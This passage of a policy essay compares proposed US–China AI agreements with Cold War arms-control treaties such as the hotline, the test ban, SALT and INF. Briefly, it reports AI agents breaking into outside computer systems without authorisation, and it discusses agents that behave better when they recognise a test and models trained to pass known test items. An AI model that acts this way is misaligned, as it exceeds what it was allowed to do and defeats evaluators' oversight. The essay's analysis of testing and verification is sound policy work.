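Much of the argument over Plan A concerns that openness. In the discussion of the announcement, one commenter warned that researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI, and wanted legal limits on sharing such knowledge. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, though he was open to stricter rules if political support appeared. Supporters pointed out that the plan already tries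 to slow algorithmic progress. One of them claimed, without giving evidence, that about 90% of that progress depends on large-scale compute.

Another participant asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm. Each could run it in a hidden project without the other's knowledge. The agreement would then depend on both being too frightened of the technology to use it. Counting chips would not solve this, because the algorithm would need so few.

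*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is incomplete because it explains how governments would see all compute but not how they would make decisions. Two governments with perfect knowledge of each other's chips could still disagree about whether a model was safe enough to train. MIRI's draft addresses this by keeping its limits in place when the two governments disagree, but that rule could lock them into a ban that one of them no longer wants.

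A broader complaint is that chip rules would lead to general surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the plan mainly covers chips costing around $40,000 each, so phones and laptops would be exempt. It adds that combining hundreds of small chips to match one of these is very inefficient. The reply is convincing as long as dangerous AI needs specialised chips, and the rest of the plan depends on the same condition. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want faster AI development, reject the premise that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

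The plan also lets compute keep growing, so in Gan's model the response window shrinks throughout the pause. In the online discussion, one contributor proposes a variant that heavily restricts the supply of chips and lets algorithmic progress continue more slowly. The contributor thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years. It would make hidden projects smaller and leave researchers freer, but both economies would have to give up far more of the growth that AI is supposed to bring.

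### What rivals could test together

A testing agreement needs much less inspection than a limit, but it can still expose secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists the main dangers of joint safety research. Such research may make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. Safety and capability are hard to separate. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers made them both better behaved and more useful.

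Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be the most suitable research topics for rivals to work on together. They are more wary of joint tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, because these involve national-security information. The tests most relevant to a catastrophe can be among the hardest to share. From a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon, a rival could learn which steps experts find hardest, and the model's answers might be dangerous too.

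The United States set a precedent for sharing a safety method without the secrets behind it in the early 1960s, when, according to Bucknall and colleagues, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both sides benefited from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperation in different fields but not the benefits, so their conclusion doesn't show that sharing protocols would prevent much harm.

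Governments can also divide the work so that they exchange little information. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls for "AI safety in parallel," which he describes as modest but vital. For example, each country could test its own models by an agreed method and publish only whether they passed. This would reveal less about capability than exchanging scores would, but each government would have to trust the other's result.

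Verification research could reduce the trust required. A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the model it tested, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. Inspectors could later check, without reading the weights, that the model in use has the same fingerprint. The system in the MIRI working paper could similarly confirm that a data centre runs only approved models. A matching fingerprint would prove that the tested model is running, but not that the test was good.

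### Turning a red line into a test

A red line such as "AI must remain under human control" is too vague to test. A more precise one would forbid an AI agent from entering an outside computer system without authorisation, which OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Testers could build a sealed copy of a network and give the agent a task that would be easier if it broke into a neighbouring system. They would run the task many times and count the break-ins. The two governments would have to agree on what counts as a break-in, how much freedom and computing time the agent gets, and how many break-ins are too many.

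If an agent behaves properly in 300 independent test runs, testers can be about 95% confident that it would misbehave less than 1% of the time under those conditions. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 runs without misbehaviour. A company running thousands of agents would need at least that much reassurance. Even then, the result would cover only situations like those in the test, and an agent that recognised the test might behave better than it would in ordinary use.

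Developers could also train a model to pass if they knew the tasks in advance. Each government could keep half of the tasks secret until the test, but it would then have to run them on the other's model, and the owner would want to be sure nobody could copy the weights. Verification would again risk exposing secrets, although a single sealed test would expose much less than permanent inspectors in every data centre.

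Some red lines concern institutions more than models. Testing a language model can't show that a human will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because that depends on how a military has built its command system. To prove it, a state would have to open one of its most secret systems to inspection. Watching behaviour instead, as Vaynman and Volpe suggest, doesn't help here, because the first visible violation might be a launch. That approach works better for a ban on break-ins, because the victim may detect the intrusion and can then complain through an incident channel.

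## Arms-control agreements reached during intense rivalry

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin described arms control as cooperation between potential enemies, whose military relation "is not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides want to avoid a war that neither wants, make the arms competition cheaper and less dangerous, and limit the damage if war comes. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), calls Schelling and Halperin's definition the most widely used and lists it with several forgotten ones. One of these, by the strategist Donald Brennan, can serve as a test because it requires arms control to reduce existing hazards by more than the risk the controls add.

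Neither the definition nor the test requires a race to stop. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons while they agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban in 1963, on rules for ships and limits on missiles in 1972, and on scrapping a whole class of missiles in 1987. Because the two sides reached agreement in all five cases, these cases can show what made agreement possible but not how often rivalry prevented it.

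### The hotline, 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev came close to nuclear war while exchanging messages that took hours to arrive. The danger was greater than Kennedy knew, because more than a hundred short-range nuclear missiles had reached Cuba without American intelligence noticing, according to Buchleiter's *Crises as Catalysts*. On 20 June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow.

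*Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, records that American negotiators proposed rapid communication between leaders in April 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis, and that Soviet negotiators proposed something similar in July. But both proposals were part of plans for general disarmament, which had little chance of success. In December, after the crisis, the Americans suggested that the two sides could adopt such measures one at a time.

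The hotline did not require either country to limit its weapons or change anything else it was doing. Each leader believed that a nuclear war would destroy his own country, so each gained if the other was well informed in a crisis. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, sees frontier AI safety as the closest current equivalent of this shared interest. He warns that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, also have military or intelligence value, and that neither the US nor China is likely to give them up.

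The hotline did require some care with secrets. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (FAS, 1963), each side gave the other four sets of teleprinters in its own language, and the United States sold the Soviet Union the encoding machines. Each side prepared the code tapes for the messages it would send and delivered them to the other through its embassy, so neither had to reveal a cipher that it used for anything else. There was little to verify, since operators could see whether the line worked.

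The hotline between Washington and Moscow only gave leaders a way to talk when they wanted to, and American negotiators chose not to list the situations in which leaders should use it. The United States used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain the movements of its Mediterranean fleet, and leaders used it again during the war of 1973. The two countries agreed to add satellite circuits in 1971 and fax machines in 1984. An AI incident channel would probably need more detailed rules, because it is meant to carry reports of failures.

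Kennedy (1963) called the link "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that broader agreements would follow. One followed within weeks, although Kennedy had to accept a narrower version than he wanted.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963

Nuclear tests in the open air did visible harm. In 1954, the American Bravo test yielded 15 megatons when its designers had expected eight. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to one crew member's death. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites a later government study suggesting that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

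The superpowers paused nuclear testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed within weeks. In 1962, the four nuclear powers of the time carried out a record 178 tests (Kimball and Boese 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). Many officials thought testing would determine who led in nuclear weapons. In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, argued that the country could achieve or maintain superiority "only through an energetic test program in all environments". The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin had earlier said that his country resumed testing because the United States was ahead, according to the American record condensed in the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

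Four months after the Joint Chiefs' warning, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. It still allowed them to test underground if the debris stayed within their own borders.

The treaty did not cover underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Instruments abroad can detect an explosion in the air, but the tremor from a small underground test looks much like an earthquake. American officials therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors. LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), a history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), records the Soviet reply that each state's own detection equipment was sufficient. The two sides also argued over the number of inspections, and Burr and Montford and TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*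 give the figures each proposed over time.

| Date | Yearly inspections the Americans wanted on Soviet soil | Yearly inspections the Soviets would accept |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |
| July 1963 | Some, for any ban on underground tests | None |

The American figure of 20 came from a plan to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors, which implies about 100 of them a year. If the Soviet Union had hidden five tests among 100 tremors and inspectors had chosen sites at random, 20 inspections would have given them a 68% chance of visiting the site of at least one secret test. The chance would have been 31% with seven inspections and 14% with three. Officials hoped to do better by using intelligence to choose the sites. President Eisenhower, Kennedy's predecessor, had also been willing to settle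 for what his acting secretary of state called "a reasonable level of deterrence".

By early 1963, the gap between the American and Soviet positions on inspections looked small enough to close, especially as Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five. But a misunderstanding had made agreement harder. In December 1962, Khrushchev had written to Kennedy accepting what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, insisted that he had said eight to ten, in an informal conversation with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter.

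Both sides also had aims for the inspection system that were unrelated to tests. Eisenhower saw inspections partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society, so Khrushchev's complaints about spying had some basis. Khrushchev admitted in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His refusal is a clear case of the transparency–security trade-off, because he was mainly trying to hide Soviet weakness rather than cheating.

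The American demand rested partly on an error. After a series of underground tests in 1958, US Air Force analysts overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had, and therefore how many inspections a ban would need. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the estimate. The Air Force work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years, according to Burr and Montford.

When the American envoy Averell Harriman reached Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev refused even a single inspection because he did not trust American assurances that inspectors would not spy. The negotiators then turned to a ban on tests in the three environments that could be monitored without inspectors, and finished in ten days. Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' support by promising vigorous underground testing, more money for the weapons laboratories and better monitoring. The Senate approved the treaty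 by 80 votes to 19.

Historians differ on how much the inspection dispute explains the failure to reach a complete test ban. ACDA's history treats it as the reason, whereas Burr and Montford also document constant pressure from the Pentagon to keep testing. Both were obstacles to a complete ban. Even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had settled on five inspections, the Senate might well have rejected the treaty, because it would have ended the testing that the Joint Chiefs demanded and conservative senators wanted a system that no one could cheat.

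The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Kimball and Boese argue that it weakened the case for a complete ban, because the public worried less about tests it could not see. Some underground tests leaked radioactive material across borders, which put both countries at risk of violating the treaty. The National Security Archive (2013) published documents showing that the two governments had a "gentlemen's agreement" not to criticise each other publicly about these leaks.

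For AI, a hidden training run resembles an underground test, while an agent's break-in abroad is closer to fallout.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972

American and Soviet warships and aircraft harassed each other for much of the 1960s. Aircraft flew close, ships sometimes bumped, and both made threatening movements. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* cites the historian David Winkler, who traces the rise in incidents to the expansion of the Soviet navy after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States proposed talks on preventing such incidents in March 1968. According to FAS, the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, seven months after a serious collision between a Soviet warship and an American destroyer.

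The US and Soviet navies were competing hard at the time. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996) quotes Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the head of the US Navy, telling a Senate committee in March 1971 that in a conventional war with the Soviet navy "we would lose". The committee voted on the navy's funding, so he had a reason to sound pessimistic. His officers still negotiated with Soviet admirals later that year.

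The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972, set rules of conduct for the two navies. Each side promised to take steps to avoid collisions, to stay out of the other's formations and to avoid manoeuvres in busy sea lanes. Ships watching the other fleet had to keep a safe distance. Neither navy gave up any ships or weapons, and both could keep spying. Compliance was easy to check because the other ship's crew saw any violation happen. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

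No great crisis immediately preceded the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement, and the negotiations took only two nine-day sessions. The encyclopedia article *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to naval staffs handling practical questions away from political attention. These officers were also trying to protect their own crews. The model spread, and the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists 12 NATO members that made such agreements with Moscow. The American agreement outlasted the Soviet Union, but goodwill between the two sides later faded. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022), American and Russian delegations toasted its fortieth anniversary in 2012. Nobody expected a similar celebration in 2022, with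 a war under way in Ukraine.

Rules for AI agents that operate abroad could follow this pattern, with technical staff meeting each year to review intrusions. The comparison is imperfect because a warship can be identified by its flag, while the victim of an AI intrusion may not know which country's system was responsible.

### SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972

The day after the naval signing, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements on nuclear missiles that resulted from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The rivalry had not eased much. Earlier that month, Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships were docked, but Brezhnev had gone ahead with the summit.

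One agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The Soviet Union kept about 1,600 on land and the United States kept 1,054, with separate ceilings for submarines. Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) describes it as "a holding action" while the two sides negotiated a broader agreement. The freeze did not cover bombers, where the United States led, or the number of warheads on each missile.

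The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against missiles. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might attack without fearing retaliation, and its rival would have to build more missiles to deter it. The treaty allowed each side two defensive sites, later reduced to one.

Each government checked the other's compliance with both agreements through national technical means, the satellites, radars and listening posts it operated from outside the other's territory. Each promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately hide launchers from it. This monitoring worked because missile silos are large, take a long time to build and don't move. It required no inspectors, so it avoided the quarrel that had limited the test ban. Gan counts the limits on strategic arms among past agreements that relied on terms the parties could check.

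Some of Nixon's officials thought missile defence was a race the United States could win. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), a study of how his administration came to accept the ABM Treaty, focuses on Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard. They believed American strengths in electronics, computing and precision manufacturing would produce defences far better than anything the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969, Laird proposed a system with 12 sites. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted a ban, because they thought such defences would make nuclear war more likely.

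Congress upset Laird's plan. In August 1969, the Senate split 50–50 on funding the first phase, which survived only on the vice president's vote. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress wouldn't pay for more than two sites in the near future, so they began to support a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same low level. Their beliefs about the race had not changed, but a limit had become the best way to keep a rival from getting ahead while their own programme was stalled.

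In April 1970, the United States proposed one or two sites each, and the Soviet Union accepted in principle. Laird and Packard regretted the offer when it seemed that Congress might fund more sites. They pushed for four American sites for each Soviet one, and American negotiators eventually reduced the demand to two for one. The Soviet Union insisted on equality, and Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger decided that nothing else was negotiable.

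The treaty also let the United States keep testing some defences, continue research into new types and withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it, all of which Laird and Packard wanted. A complete ban would have been easier to check, because any test would have been a violation, but they accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating to keep these options. Supporters of a ban saw the treaty as permanent, while Laird's side saw it as a way to gain time. The United States withdrew in 2002.

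The ABM Treaty is the strongest evidence among the five cases that people who believe in a race can accept a limit on the weapon they hope to win with. They needed a domestic reason to think that they would fall behind without the limit. Something similar could happen if American voters blocked enough new data centres, since a cap on both countries' compute might then look better than China building alone. However, no one in the Trump administration has made this argument publicly, and Laird's side supported the treaty expecting to move beyond its limits eventually.

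### The INF Treaty, 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went much further, eliminating all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

The dispute began in the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union started to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit any city in western Europe. In 1979, NATO decided to station American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. President Reagan proposed in 1981 that neither side should have any such missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, its negotiators walked out.

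These missiles were dangerous because they could arrive so quickly, though neither side expected them to win a war by themselves. Soviet leaders feared that the American Pershing II could reach command posts in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes, too fast for a considered response. Eliminating the missiles gave leaders on both sides more time to think. Both sides could still keep similar missiles on ships and aircraft, maintain their long-range arsenals, and reuse the warheads from the missiles they destroyed.

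The inspection rules were far more extensive than in 1963. Inspectors visited declared missile bases, counted what they found and watched the other side destroy it. For the first three years, each country could also carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year, the number the Soviet Union had rejected in 1960. Inspectors lived for years outside the gates of one missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Because the treaty banned the missiles entirely, finding a single one after the deadline would have proved a violation.

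The United States had long asked for this kind of access. According to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*, it usually wanted inspection before disarmament because, as an open society, it had fewer secrets to protect, while the Soviet Union wanted disarmament first. The roles briefly reversed in 1987. After the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted very intrusive inspections, the Reagan administration dropped its demand to search any suspicious site at short notice, partly because American intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings. The United States might hesitate in the same way over AI, because its companies have more model secrets to protect than China's do.

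Of the five agreements, the INF Treaty is the closest to a verifiable limit on AI, because both sides gave up weapons they had already paid for and let each other inspect the results. But the rivalry was easing when it was signed, two years after Gorbachev took power, so it is weaker evidence than the agreements of 1963 and 1972 of what governments will accept while they still see each other as determined opponents.

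### Telling a rival about weapon locks

The United States told the Soviet Union about its nuclear weapon locks without a treaty. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's top lawyer, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech. The United States made clear that it would welcome the Soviet Union adopting similar locks.

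Sharing the idea made sense even if the Soviet Union gave nothing in return, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans and a lock does not make a weapon more powerful. The Soviet Union later developed its own locks, but it is unclear from the record how much the American example influenced them.

Locks on nuclear weapons also made the arms race more tolerable by letting the United States keep weapons at bases across Europe with less fear that an ally's soldiers would seize and use one. Methods for keeping AI agents within their permitted limits could have a similar effect, because companies would deploy agents more widely once they trusted them. Unlike locks, these methods might also make a rival's systems more capable.

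### Whether a crisis opened the way

People who hope for an AI agreement often say that it will take a crisis. The five cases support this only in part.

| Agreement | Recent confrontation | Earliest proposal | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Cuba, eight months earlier | 1962, before Cuba | Made no difference |
| Partial Test Ban | Cuba, nine months earlier | 1959 | United States |
| Incidents at Sea | Collisions, but no great crisis | 1968 | Disputed |
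| SALT I and ABM | None between the superpowers on the scale of Cuba | Mid-1960s | Roughly level, with different strengths |
| INF | The tension of 1983, four years earlier | 1981 | Soviet Union, in this class of missile |

Only the 1963 agreements came soon after a brush with nuclear war. Kennedy and Khrushchev both called for progress on arms control in the letters that ended the Cuban crisis, so the timing was not just a coincidence. But Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial test ban until late spring 1963. Burr and Montford attribute his change of mind largely to secret letters and to a conciliatory speech Kennedy gave in June. Harriman thought Khrushchev also wanted to isolate China, which was preparing to test its own bomb and had quarrelled bitterly with Moscow.

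Buchleiter makes the best case for the crisis explanation. In his account, the crisis created an opening that officials could use because they already had a proposal ready. Before the crisis, while the talks were deadlocked, ACDA had worked out a partial ban that needed no inspectors, and its proposals became the basis of the treaty. If he is right, detailed proposals such as MIRI's draft treaty could matter more after a frightening AI incident than they do now.

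Crises also set back arms control. In May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane just before a summit where leaders might have agreed on a test ban. The Berlin crisis helped end the pause in nuclear testing in 1961. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the start of SALT by more than a year. These crises left leaders angry with each other, whereas the Cuban missile crisis left leaders on both sides afraid of nuclear war.

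Historians disagree about whether fear also led to the INF Treaty. Many accounts hold that Soviet leaders mistook Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, for preparations to attack, and that this nearly caused a nuclear war. Buchleiter notes that later documents undermine this story and cites the historian Simon Miles, who argues that Warsaw Pact leaders never seriously considered the exercise a likely cover for a first strike. Reports that they had may still have alarmed Reagan. In either case, the treaty came four years after the exercise, under a different Soviet leader.

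### Whether one side negotiated from strength

A competing explanation is that the weaker side agrees when it sees that it cannot win. On this view, the United States should extend its AI lead before negotiating.

The INF Treaty gives this view its best support. The Soviet Union rejected a ban on intermediate-range missiles in 1981, when NATO had none of its own to trade, and accepted one after American missiles had arrived in Europe. It also destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States did. But the Soviets first responded to the American deployment by walking out of the talks. They agreed to the treaty only after Gorbachev took over, and historians disagree about whether American pressure, Soviet economic trouble or his own convictions mattered most. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that he and Reagan both wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons eventually, but that some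 observers think domestic weakness explains his concessions. The American missiles gave him something to bargain for, but earlier Soviet leaders had refused a deal when they faced the same missiles.

The American nuclear lead made a test ban easier to defend in Washington but harder for Moscow to accept. In 1958, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told Eisenhower that a ban would preserve important American advantages. The same lead gave the Soviet military a reason to resume testing in 1961, and it made inspectors more threatening to Khrushchev because they would have seen how far behind the Soviet Union was.

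China could be in a similar position over compute. American companies have far more of it, so an inspection that counted chips would show Washington exactly how large the gap was and which Chinese projects lacked hardware. A larger American lead would make that information more sensitive. Chinese officials might then refuse inspections even if they did not intend to cheat.

The strength explanation fits the 1972 limits least well. The superpowers were roughly equal, and Washington hardliners supported the ABM Treaty because they feared that Congress would leave the United States weaker. When they tried to turn American technical strength into a four-to-one advantage, they only delayed the treaty. Soviet motives remain uncertain in all five cases because historians have far fewer Soviet documents than American ones.

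All five agreements came after negotiators separated a narrow question from a larger one they could not settle, which helps explain their timing better than crises or strength do. Negotiators took the hotline out of the plans for general disarmament, and in July 1963 they stopped insisting that a test ban cover underground tests or be tied to a non-aggression pact that Moscow wanted. Naval officers handled ship collisions separately from other superpower diplomacy. In 1971, the SALT negotiators agreed to settle missile defence fully and offensive missiles only temporarily. Gorbachev at first refused to conclude an INF deal unless Reagan limited his planned space-based missile defence, but he dropped that condition in February 1987.

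Negotiating one question separately worked only if each side could accept leaving the others unresolved. Kennedy could sign the test ban because it let the Joint Chiefs keep underground testing. Similarly, Treasury Secretary Bessent has separated human control of major military operations from the AI race, and Beijing can accept that because China gives up little by doing so. Chinese leaders have less reason to leave chip controls out of talks on a compute limit, since those controls determine how much compute China would have when the limit took effect.

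## Agreements that failed, were broken or left out the most valued weapon

The Cold War negotiators who succeeded first narrowed the scope of their talks. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, American and Soviet diplomats tried and failed to settle the whole future of atomic energy in one agreement. This is the closest historical case to a negotiation over AI in which one side leads and many of its officials think the lead will be decisive.

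### The Baruch Plan, 1946

Stalin started a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, the month the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. That December, his government agreed to a United Nations commission that would work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful.

The American proposal to this commission grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the consultants assumed inspection alone could not prevent cheating. They wanted an international authority to own and run every mine, refinery and reactor that could contribute to a bomb. Inspectors would then not have to judge what a national plant was for, because any such plant that the authority did not own would be a violation. The authority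 would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch kept the authority but left much of the mining and refining to private companies. He also insisted that violators be punished swiftly and that no member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that a country needed "more than words to reassure it" before it would give up "any winning weapons". Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse.

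| | Baruch's proposal | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up the authority and survey the world's uranium and thorium | Ban atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | Once the controls are fully working, with no date set | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who runs dangerous plants | The international authority | National governments |
| Inspection | Free access for the authority's staff | To be worked out after the ban |
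| Punishment | Immediate, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

Each side wanted the other to make its main concession first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits while the United States still had all its bombs and could make more. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had agreed how to check that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

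An earlier State Department draft had let the stages overlap, so that neither side would have to finish its part before the other began. This would have made each step less one-sided, but under any timetable only the American concession could be reversed. If the deal broke down, the United States could rebuild its bombs, since it would keep the engineers and the knowledge, but the Soviet Union could not make the locations of its mines and factories secret again. Counting AI chips raises the same problem, because a paused training run can restart, but a country cannot undo the disclosure of where its data centres are.

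Soviet leaders had good reason to fear what inspectors would learn. During the American nuclear monopoly, several senior American generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and a list of Soviet atomic sites would have given them targets. Soviet officials also doubted that the authority would be neutral. One of their scientific advisers, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, expected it to be American in practice.

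Moscow came to sound more open to inspection in public. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from November 1946 in which Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked Stalin to let him propose permanent international control with "special inspection bodies". Stalin agreed within two days. Skobel'tsyn had warned a few weeks earlier that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. The bomb programme continued throughout, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides at the time that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. The episode is a reason not to treat either government's public support for AI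 safeguards as evidence of what it would accept.

On 30 December 1946, the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test.

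### Whether any terms could have worked

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce it. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have saved the talks. They think success would have required a very different world, such as one where Stalin had died in 1945 and his successors had sought an accommodation, or one where the two countries had been equally strong.

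The evidence, which is stronger on the Soviet side, indicates that the Soviet and American governments both valued the atomic bomb highly and underrated the danger of competing for it. In simple models of racing, that combination produces a prisoner's dilemma. Stalin does not seem to have feared the bomb's destructive power or an arms race very much, and he expected to catch up. American officials were also fairly relaxed about a race. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to make up for it. Many of his colleagues expected the American monopoly to last many years, though two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

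The US nuclear monopoly gave less diplomatic leverage than American leaders had hoped. Secretary of State James Byrnes first tried to use the bomb to put pressure on Moscow and turned to international control only when he saw that this wasn't working. A leader in AI might similarly overestimate the leverage its lead provides. Americans still had reason to value the bomb, since many of them saw it as the only counterweight to the much larger Soviet army in Europe.

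Baruch had told the public so often that abolishing the veto was essential that he had little room to compromise on it. Critics such as Wallace pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, whatever happened in the Security Council. Race framing is said to block agreement in the same way, by making it hard for negotiators to back down from what they have told voters. But a more flexible Baruch would still have faced Stalin, so his rhetoric only made a very unlikely agreement slightly less likely.

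Baruch also estimated what would now be called the response window, the time other countries would have to react to a violation. He thought another country would need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but perhaps only 12 months if it seized one of the authority's plants on its territory, and less if it had prepared in secret. Spreading the plants around the world would have made the scheme fairer, but it would also have let more countries build a bomb quickly by seizing one. Sharing advanced AI facilities between countries would involve the same trade-off.

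### Multiple warheads and SALT I

The missile freeze of 1972 limited the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both superpowers were developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allowed one missile to send several warheads to different targets. The United States had started testing them in 1968 and was well ahead.

MIRVs made a crisis more dangerous because they gave an advantage to whoever fired first. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one missile in its silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one. With six warheads per missile, a single missile can destroy three, along with the 18 warheads they carry. Each side then has a reason to launch before it loses its own missiles.

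Some American officials saw the problem early, including Gerard Smith, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He argued for a ban on MIRVs in 1969 and warned that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted MIRVs left unrestricted. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), they hoped the weapon would restore the superiority the United States had enjoyed in the early 1960s, because the Vietnam War had left Congress and the public unwilling to pay for a larger arsenal. Nixon told his military chiefs in 1971 that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves". The following year, Kissinger assured senators that the agreement had confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage.

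The advantage did not last. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year. Because the freeze had left it with more and larger missiles, it could eventually put more warheads on them than the United States could put on its own. Smith's agency had predicted in 1969 that the largest Soviet missiles could carry eight warheads each by 1978.

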